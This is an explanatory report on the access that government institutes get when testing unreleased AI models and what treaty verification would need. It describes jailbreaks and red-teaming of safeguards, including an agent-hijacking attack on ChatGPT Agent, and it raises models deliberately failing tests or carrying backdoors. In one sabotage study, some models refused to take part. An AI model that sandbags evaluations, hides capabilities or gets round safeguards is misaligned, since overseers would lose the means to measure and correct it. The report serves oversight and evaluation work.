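# Model access in government AI testing agreements and the access that treaty verification would need

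## Testing agreements, treaty verification and the kinds of access

A testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement in which an AI company lets a government institute test its models, often before their public release. The two main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Both run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected computer network or give useful advice on growing a dangerous virus.

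Treaty verification is a different job from testing models before release. If states agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the others were keeping the agreement, even if one of them was trying to deceive the rest. The testing institutes are an obvious source of experience because their staff already examine models, but how much of that experience applies to verification depends on the access they have. There are at least seven kinds of access, and a tester can have plenty of one and none of another: permission to send queries; versions of the model without safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitors that prevent misuse); fine-tuning and a view of the model's internals; enough time and a legal right to test; training records; entry to facilities; and proof of which model is running.

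Both institutes have changed their names. The British one was the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. The American one was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, according to his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop was using that name by 28 October, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The new name probably follows from that order. CAISI here means the American body under all three names.

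### How government testing began

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. Sunak got each of them to agree to give his government access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and in June he told a London conference that the companies had committed to "early or priority access". Officials then had to work out what the phrase meant, because they had negotiated the wording but none of the technical detail. It could mean a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on a secure government computer, or a link to a model on the company's own machines, where the company's staff might watch the tests.

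The government asked for the weights. The companies refused to consider it because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would lead others to ask. Officials decided that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind and dropped the request. The two sides compromised on the worry that the companies would watch the tests. The companies would not log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would not enter classified information. So testing began with the model on the company's computers and the government connecting remotely.

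The next step was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, which together "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The participants accepted that governments have a role in testing both before and after release, and Britain launched UK AISI as its contribution. No company undertook in the statement to give the new institute access to an unreleased model. The UK government's press release at the summit's close, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, described an agreed plan for testing models "both pre- and post-deployment", which makes the agreement sound firmer than it was. China signed the general Bletchley Declaration but is not among the governments listed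 in the testing statement, which matters for any attempt to build a treaty on these arrangements.

The weakness of the understanding became clear in spring 2024. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with UK AISI before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave a more positive account in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May. He wrote that his staff had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. He did not name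 the model or the companies, and the testing of one model is consistent with what Politico reported.

TIME reported in January 2025 that UK AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch. By then the institute had £100 million in public funding, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. In 2026 the think tank CEPA said the institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models.

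The Americans started later and used written memoranda. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced one memorandum of understanding with Anthropic and another with OpenAI on 29 August 2024, each providing a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. The British and American institutes ran joint tests before the end of 2024. In May 2026 the US government added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the two older deals (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

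Outsiders know much less about the terms of testing agreements than about their announcements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant deeper access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. General policy can also go unpublished. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

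### Measuring a capability and checking a rule

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what good testing requires: a helpful-only version of the model (one without training to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch safeguards off, a way to fine-tune the model, and regular technical discussions with the company staff who know it best, including about their own test results. The developer supplies all of these, so the evaluator has to trust that the helpful-only version is as capable as the one the public will get, and that the staff have mentioned the results that matter. That trust is reasonable when the company wants to find its own model's dangers.

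A treaty verifier has to allow for the possibility that the party under inspection is cheating, and the rule covers everything that party does, including anything it has not declared. If a tester finds that a model can write a working attack on a bank's network, that finding holds regardless of who supplied the model or what they hoped the test would show. A negative result could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the tester prompted it badly, or that the developer trained it to fail this kind of test. Neither result shows whether the party has a second model in an undeclared building.

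Let *c* be a model's true ability at some task and *s* the best score a tester gets out of it. Leaving aside luck and grading errors, *s* can never exceed *c*. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training, raises *s* towards *c*, but the tester does not know how much of the gap remains. (Scores can also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later grade, which is why UK AISI keeps the two sets apart.) A developer who wants early warning can act on *s*, but if a treaty forbids the release of models whose ability exceeds some threshold *T*, its verifiers need to know that *c* is below *T*, and they cannot infer that from a score below *T*.

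UK AISI staff wrote in *Early lessons* that the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME much the same. He added that, with the access he had then, some experiments that would give more confidence could be done only inside the companies. The institute lists "verification" among the benefits of independent testing, but by that it means checking companies' claims about their products, which is a narrower task than checking a rival state's conduct.

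Government testing and treaty verification overlap because both have to guard against cheating. The no-logging compromise exists because some researchers feared from the start that a company able to watch the British tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. But the tester has to trust the company's promise to keep no logs. Treaty verification would have to work even against a party determined to cheat, while government testing has guarded only against mild temptation.

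Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies, which give a rough measure of the gap between the access in testing agreements and the access that treaty verification would need. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on information that the company provides. Only at the highest level can the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A state has more places to hide things than a company does, and more people practised at hiding them, so the gap is, if anything, wider for a treaty inspector.

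A treaty inspectorate also needs both sides to believe it, and CAISI's findings would carry little weight with Beijing. Its mandate from the U.S. Department of Commerce includes evaluating the AI systems of US adversaries and representing US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this prevents CAISI from measuring a model well.

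### Four kinds of access

The usual terms classify access by how much of the model a tester can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) takes the first three of these terms from earlier work led by Stephen Casper, one of its co-authors.

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, without seeing its internals. To avoid breaking its own ban on classified questions, UK AISI asked for help designing an experiment on a harmless virus and graded the answer, since a model that can do this can do the same for a dangerous virus. The term describes what the tester sees and doesn't specify which version of the model is answering, so Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model as black-box, along with access to snapshots (saved versions from earlier in training) and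 the model's written reasoning.

Grey-box access adds some internals or controls, such as log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next pieces of text) or the ability to fine-tune the model on the tester's own examples. If a model would give the right one-word answer to a dangerous question once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks it a hundred times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A tester who can look up the log-probability of that word gets the one-in-a-thousand figure from a single query.

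White-box access is full access to the model's weights and internal states. A tester with this access could record the model's activations, the values it computes on the way to an answer, both when it tries hard and when it fails on purpose. The tester could then train a simple detector to tell the two apart and run it during a real test. The weights can stay within the company if the tester uses an interface that allows any analysis or works on the company's premises.

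Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, logs and internal test results. For example, if the developer's own report on hacking tests shows twice the score an outside tester got from the same model, the tester knows that the outside test underestimated the model's hacking ability.

### Model access, information and time

How much testers can learn also depends on their background knowledge and how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues split access into three dimensions. The first, model access, ranges from none before release through black-box and grey-box to white-box. The second, model information, overlaps heavily with outside-the-box access. It covers training data, the planned deployment set-up, internal evaluations and safety measures, and a company can disclose a little, a fair amount or nearly everything about each. The third,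 testing time, ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days, although as far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no frontier company had yet given outside testers more than 20.

From these they build three access levels, intended to match three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including snapshots, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, and filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training data; the model's standing instructions; brief statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
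| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool and run-time settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box, plus full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

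The summary labels only loosely match what each level includes. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as "minimal information", yet it includes the design and performance of the developer's safety filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1, because they found no frontier company that had disclosed more. They worked from public documents and acknowledge that companies may in fact provide something different. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. AL3 is more experimental, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

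More of one dimension of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities give a tester more information per query, which helps when there are few days to test, while extensive documents are of little use to someone with no time to read them. But this substitution soon reaches its limit. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a particular trigger, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even for a tester who has the entire training set. Deeper access also creates risks for the company. An outsider can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

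Charnock and colleagues designed the scheme for dangerous capability evaluations, and it leaves out information that treaty verification would need. Even at AL3, the information they list does not include a record of how much computation the developer used, or where. An evaluator can manage without that record because the model is available to test, but an inspector would need it to find an undeclared model.

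### An illustrative treaty

A concrete treaty makes it easier to judge how useful each kind of access is. The hypothetical treaty below has three rules and is not based on any government's proposal.

1. No party carries out an undeclared training run above a set number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a run's size). The evidence is an account of where the party's AI chips are and what they have been doing, supported by training logs and complete enough that a missing run would leave a visible gap.
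2. No party releases a model above a capability threshold. The evidence is a capability evaluation of every model before release, with elicitation strong enough that a low score means low ability.
3. The model in service must be the one that inspectors tested. The evidence is proof, renewed for as long as the service runs, that the weights answering users are the weights the inspectors examined.

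Existing testing agreements come closest to verifying the rule on release, because the institutes already evaluate capabilities. The ban on undeclared training runs concerns chips, buildings and electricity, so testing a declared model cannot verify it. The rule about the model in service matters because pre-release tests may be run on a different model from the one released. In *Early lessons*, the UK AI Security Institute suggested doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and sufficiently similar to the one the company will release, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to define "similar". Using proxies is a sensible way for evaluators to save time, but under the treaty a party could pass the tests with a weaker model and then put a stronger one into service.

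## Sending queries to unreleased models

Most published government results on unreleased models come from black-box access. This is the easiest kind of access for a company to grant, because the company keeps the weights and doesn't have to let anyone into its buildings.

### How a test runs

The company first opens a programming interface to a snapshot of the model so that the institute's software can send queries automatically. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, described the rest of the procedure in their technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

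Some tests are question sets. The institute's software sends each question to the model and collects the answer. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct ones checks the grading.

Agent tasks take more work, because the institute has to build a program that carries out the model's actions. The program sends a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to list the files on a computer. The program runs that command on a sealed-off virtual machine, adds the result to the record and sends the next prompt. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of steps. The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, software for reverse-engineering compiled programs.

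A fault in the institute's program can look like a failure by the model, so the staff ran a separate set of practice tasks, read the transcripts, and repaired the prompts and tools before they ran the real tests. Even so, UK AISI discovered after its full run that its Python tool was timing out and that staff had stored the target machine's name in a system setting instead of in the prompt. Scores rose once it fixed these faults. In other cases the model had found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, and staff marked those attempts correct by hand.

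Finally, the institutes report to the developer. In both of their joint tests in 2024, they shared findings with the company before it released the model. The public learned of the findings four weeks after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after the release of OpenAI's o1.

These tests take many queries. One hacking benchmark has 40 challenges, and the American institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. Testing one model on that benchmark can therefore take up to 40,000 queries. Any cap on queries limits how much an institute can test in the time it has.

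### Early access to Gemini

Google DeepMind described an early version of this arrangement in *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models. The company gave a small number of outside groups black-box access to a December 2023 snapshot of Gemini Ultra for "a number of weeks", through a chat window or a programming interface. The groups chose their own methods and wrote their own reports. They did not get the weights, the training data or the model before its final training. The snapshot had safety training and filters. Groups using the programming interface could turn some filters down or off, but Google wanted most testing done with the filters on, as an ordinary user would encounter them.

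Google did not name the groups. TIME later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that UK AISI had tested Gemini Ultra before its release. Two of the three said UK AISI had found no significant new risks. How reliable that finding is depends on the access UK AISI had. If it had the access Google described, it was testing a model trained to refuse some requests. When such a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester doesn't learn whether the model could have answered.

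AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, made this criticism in 2024 and called the sharing minimal. It argued that evaluators need somewhat deeper access than users will have, because if they still can't get dangerous help from a model, that is stronger evidence that users won't either. To assess the risk from stolen weights, evaluators need even deeper access, since a thief could do anything with the weights.

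Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had much the same access in 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), they had black-box access to an early preview for several weeks and could switch the filters off, but they did not test the final version. They also gave Google their prompts and the model's responses. That helps the company fix problems, but testers who share their prompts can't count on those prompts being new to the company in later tests.

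The British government discloses little about its own access. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from January 2026 that noted UK AISI had tested Gemini 3 before release and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided the same access to their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested.

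### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two joint tests of 2024 are the best-documented examples of government black-box testing. The first covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Anthropic disclosed the test at the time in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. Each institute ran its own tests, which together covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes ran many of the same tasks on three already public models: the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

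CAISI tested the model's biology skills with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as reading DNA sequences and finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. With software tools, the model did slightly better than human experts on the sequence questions. It matched them on reading tables and did clearly worse on the other three question sets. UK AISI also tested these skills but did not publish the results.

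CAISI's hacking test was Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden "flag", usually a random string of text. UK AISI had 47 challenges of its own, 32 of them private. Its experts graded them by the skill a person would need, from "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security) through "apprentice" (one to three years in the profession) to higher levels.

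UK AISI also had people step in when the model got stuck, to find out how much help it needed. In one hard task, the model reliably found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the one that mattered, even with hints. In another, it correctly planned how to redirect a victim's internet traffic but could not carry out the plan.

In the software tests, CAISI had the model improve small machine-learning systems, scoring no improvement as 0 per cent and the best human result as 100 per cent. UK AISI used its own tasks in software engineering and general reasoning.

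UK AISI tested the safeguards with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) that it had written for the previous Sonnet. The unchanged jailbreak got the new model to comply with 78 per cent of a set of harmful requests on a single attempt, and with 98 per cent within five attempts. It lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions only slightly, from 60.6 to 60.1 per cent. So a tester without a helpful-only model may be able to partly make up for it by jailbreaking the ordinary model.

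### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed nearly the same procedure as before. They added the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the comparison models and published no test of safeguards. According to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped CAISI with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

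The main scores from the two tests are below, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges: solved within ten attempts | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI hacking challenges, non-expert level: solved within ten attempts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK AISI hacking challenges, apprentice level: solved within ten attempts | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
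| Improving machine-learning systems, 9 tasks: average score | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI software engineering: success rate | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI general reasoning: success rate | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

(The summary in the o1 technical report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 per cent, but the detailed results and the institutes' shorter summary both have 36.)

On most tests, o1 did about as well as the comparison models or somewhat worse. The exception was Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the gap alone is not strong evidence that o1 is better. But o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did, which is harder to attribute to chance.

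In biology, o1 scored below human experts on most question sets. CAISI rewrote some of the multiple-choice questions so that the model had to supply its own answer, and scores generally fell, which suggests that the options had been helping. Some of the wrong answers were very close. For example, o1 gave the length of one DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379.

The upgraded Sonnet appears in both tests, as the subject in October and as a comparison model in December. Its score rose from 32.5 to 35 per cent on Cybench and from 36 to 46 on UK AISI's apprentice tasks, but fell from 57 to 49 on the machine-learning tasks. Between the tests, the institutes changed some of their tools and tasks, and CAISI raised its limit on messages per machine-learning attempt from 60 to 100. The institutes also used a pre-release version of the model in the first test and the public version in the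 second. Chance could account for much of the change too. These causes can't be separated using the published figures, so a difference of a few points between two models in tests like these is weak evidence that one is more capable.

All these models are now far behind the best. UK AISI reported in 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Longer tasks also take more queries per attempt, so the same quota allows fewer attempts.

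### The limits that the institutes stated

OpenAI supplied an early snapshot of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The snapshot also lacked some of the mitigations that OpenAI planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and the published scores reflect these changes. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

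In both reports, the institutes warned against reading the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release. They had tested a few domains for a limited time, with one simple agent design, and had spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person. Users would have more time and would probably find better techniques. UK AISI said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability.

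The cap on messages is one reason to take that seriously. CAISI found that the upgraded Sonnet solved almost no additional challenges between 50 and 100 messages. But o1 was still solving new challenges after the other models had levelled off, so it might well have solved more with a higher limit.

These reports are candid, and their caveats suit a test meant to give early warning. A treaty inspector could not accept those caveats as easily, because the treaty's rule on release requires the inspector to judge the version about to go on sale. A report on an earlier version that makes "no claims about other versions" does not cover that later version.

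### What companies have reported about access

Testing agreements are mostly unpublished, so the best comparison between companies comes from a questionnaire by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asks AI companies which of five levels of access was the highest they gave any outside tester before release: the ordinary interface with its filters on; the same interface with filters off; a helpful-only or base model without filters; fine-tuning; or direct access to the model's internals or weights.

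The table has the newest published answers for each company. The 2026 answers are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and those for xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai are from the late 2025 edition.

| Company and model | Highest access for any outside tester | Query caps | Does the company keep the queries? | Who may publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (2026) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Higher than for customers, but capped | Not if the tester asks and it is technically feasible | Testers, with OpenAI's approval for pre-release results; OpenAI publishes excerpts or summaries; some findings stay internal |
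| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Filters off | Higher than for customers, but capped | No, though testers share some by agreement | The company, in its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Higher than for customers, but capped | No answer | No answer |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | No answer | No answer | No answer | Testers, after company review; the company also publishes a summary |
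| xAI, Grok-4 (2025) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Higher than for customers, but capped | No | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 (2025) | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | None | No | Testers, freely after release |

These answers are the companies' own accounts, and they cover all external testers, not only governments. Google DeepMind named three private testers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Meta's list for Muse Spark includes no government institute either. OpenAI named both CAISI and UK AISI among the testers of GPT-5.5, but the helpful-only model in its answer could have gone to any of the other testers on its list instead.

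Even so, no company in these surveys reported giving testers fine-tuning or access to internals, in 2025 or in 2026. OpenAI gave the same answer on access for GPT-5.5 as it had for o3 a year earlier, when the Future of Life Institute asked in mid-2025. In one improvement since the o1 test, OpenAI reported that outside testers of both o3 and GPT-5.5 had received the final release candidates as well as early snapshots.

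The answers also show how easily voluntary access can start and stop. xAI reported no outside testing in mid-2025 but reported some for Grok-4 later that year. Z.ai said in late 2025 that a research academy under a Chinese ministry had tested GLM-4.6, but in 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside testing.

A company that keeps a tester's queries has the test questions and may train its next model on them. UK AISI writes private hacking challenges partly to avoid this. In late 2025, Anthropic's public documentation described outside testing with settings that prevent storage, although the company left the question blank in 2026. OpenAI said that it can't always offer zero retention for new models before release, which is when the institutes test them. The EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories from undermining a test by storing or analysing the queries without the tester's permission.

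Governments themselves choose to keep some test results secret. According to OpenAI, some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, as with some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI. A government has good reasons not to publish what information a model can provide about pathogens. But a party to a treaty would want to see the evidence that its rival had passed, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what inspectors disclose and to whom.

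### What a success proves

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, even if its other attempts fail. The challenge noisy-crc was one of three cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. The fastest human team had taken 36 minutes to solve it, and o1 succeeded in one of ten attempts. The answer was a random string, so o1 could not have found it by a lucky guess.

A success does not show how the model achieved it. Cybench is public, so its solutions may have been in the model's training data. UK AISI checked for this by comparing scores on its public and private challenges. Scores were slightly lower on the private ones, which could be a sign of memorisation, but there were too few tasks to be sure. Multiple-choice questions are even weaker evidence, because random guessing gets about a quarter of them right when there are four options. Private tasks with answers that can't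 be guessed avoid both problems, and success on them is about as strong as evidence from queries gets.

### What failures prove

A run of failures proves much less. In UK AISI's tests, o1 failed all ten attempts at an easy challenge called "my first pwnie", while each version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it once in ten attempts. If o1's true chance of success were also one in ten, it would still fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. So the result is compatible with o1 being as good at this task as the other two.

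The general calculation is short. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on one attempt, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The chance of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 attempts with no successes, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below about 3 per cent. After 1,000, the bound is 0.3 per cent. For ten attempts, the approximation gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent. On 22 Cybench challenges, o1 failed all ten attempts, and its true success rate on any one of them could have been as high as one in four.

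If the true success rate were at the upper bound, a second batch of *n* attempts would contain at least one success 95 per cent of the time. Failing *n* times therefore gives little assurance against someone who can also try *n* times, and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. To give assurance against people who will make more attempts than the tester did, the tester needs a far lower bound than a few dozen attempts can give.

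To show that a model succeeds at a task less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a single success. At 100 messages per attempt, that is three million queries, or about 150 a minute, day and night, for two weeks. None of the companies that reported a cap on queries has said how high it is, but few testers would want to use their whole allowance on one task.

The bound also applies only to the task and prompting method that produced the failures, so even a thousand failures don't rule out success with a better method. Changing the method changes *p*, sometimes by a lot. In the o1 test, CAISI asked the model each of 33 questions about cloning DNA 20 times and took its most frequent answer. This raised o1 to the level of human experts, which it had not reached with single answers.

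So queries can catch a violation of the treaty's rule on release much more easily than they can confirm compliance. If the developer has trained its model to fail tests on purpose, the model might fail all 30,000 attempts, and the inspectors would have measured only how it behaves under inspection.

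## Versions without safeguards and a view of the safeguards

A model can also fail a test because its safeguards stopped it. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model itself declines harmful requests. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that read the user's messages and the model's replies and block anything that looks harmful. Monitors flag suspicious conversations, and the company can then ban the account.

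A company can turn off filters and bans by changing a setting. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model, so the tester needs a helpful-only model. (A tester with permission to fine-tune the ordinary model can also train the refusals away.)

### What each version shows

Suppose a tester asks three versions of a model the same 100 questions about dangerous pathogens. In this invented example, the helpful-only version gives 80 useful answers, the ordinary model with its filters off gives 30, and the finished product gives 2. Refusal training therefore prevents 50 useful answers and the filters prevent another 28. A tester with access only to the finished product would see 2 useful answers and couldn't tell whether the model is incapable of giving more or its safeguards are blocking them, which matters because safeguards can fail.

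Refusals can also weaken tests unrelated to weapons. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research tasks. It found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part. A model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it, so each refusal leaves less evidence for the finding of no sabotage.

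A tester who has only the ordinary model must break through its safeguards before measuring its ability. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described this work in May 2026. UK AISI's red team, the staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. They got weapons information from a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name by using a program that sent it thousands of prompts. With a helpful-only model, they could have spent that time measuring what the model knew.

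*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. It also recommends giving government institutes the version without safeguards, under strict security. The security matters because this version, though the most informative to test, is also the most dangerous if it leaks. Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology.

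### The 2025 collaborations

The most detailed public accounts of this kind of access are two company posts from 12 September 2025: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The institutes confirmed the work more briefly in UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). UK AISI said both companies had given it the in-depth access it needed, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST referred readers to the companies' posts. The itemised lists below therefore come from the companies.

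| | OpenAI, to UK AISI | Anthropic, to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From May 2025 through the August release of GPT-5, then continuing | About a year up to September 2025, then continuing |
| Versions of the model | Helpful-only variants with certain guardrails removed | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded |
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes, including several early versions of its classifiers |
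| Documents and design details | Internal policy guidance on biological misuse; details of the safeguards' design | Safeguard architecture; known vulnerabilities; reports on safeguards; detailed content rules, with specific prohibited requests and grading criteria |
| View of the safeguards at work | Reasoning text of the monitor models | Live classifier scores |
| Settings | Some mitigations off when needed; account bans off | Several levels of protection |
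| Contact | Meetings about once a week | Daily channels in critical phases; frequent technical discussions |
| Published result | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | Several types of vulnerability, with no total given |

OpenAI describes its helpful-only variants as having "certain guardrails" removed, so others may have remained. It lists these items only for UK AISI. Its account of CAISI's work describes early access to one product.

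### How UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single attack methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. Its team attacked prototype safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The work covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI also built special configurations in response to the team's results, so that the team could test one part of the system at a time.

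UK AISI could read the monitor models' reasoning and see what they had detected and what they had missed, whereas an ordinary attacker usually learns only that an attempt has failed. Account bans were turned off, so the team could continue after setting off many flags. OpenAI acknowledged that real attackers have neither advantage, and that some of the flaws would have been much harder for them to find.

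OpenAI fixed reported flaws by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining its classifiers. It also closed gaps that let harmful material pass in or out unchecked. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off many flags, so OpenAI would probably catch and ban a real attacker. This conclusion is partly a prediction, because the team worked with bans off and did not learn when OpenAI would have banned them.

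In its July 2025 work with OpenAI, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the product was built, and later attacked the released version. The staff found two new flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

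That speed is a good argument for this kind of cooperation. It also depended on a company that wanted to know about the problem.

### How the institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's collaboration centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They could develop an attack against an unprotected model and then adapt it to versions with increasingly strong protection. They could also use the helpful-only version as a standard for grading jailbreaks. If a jailbreak produces a vague answer to a dangerous question, the tester can compare it with the helpful-only model's answer to see how much the attack obtained.

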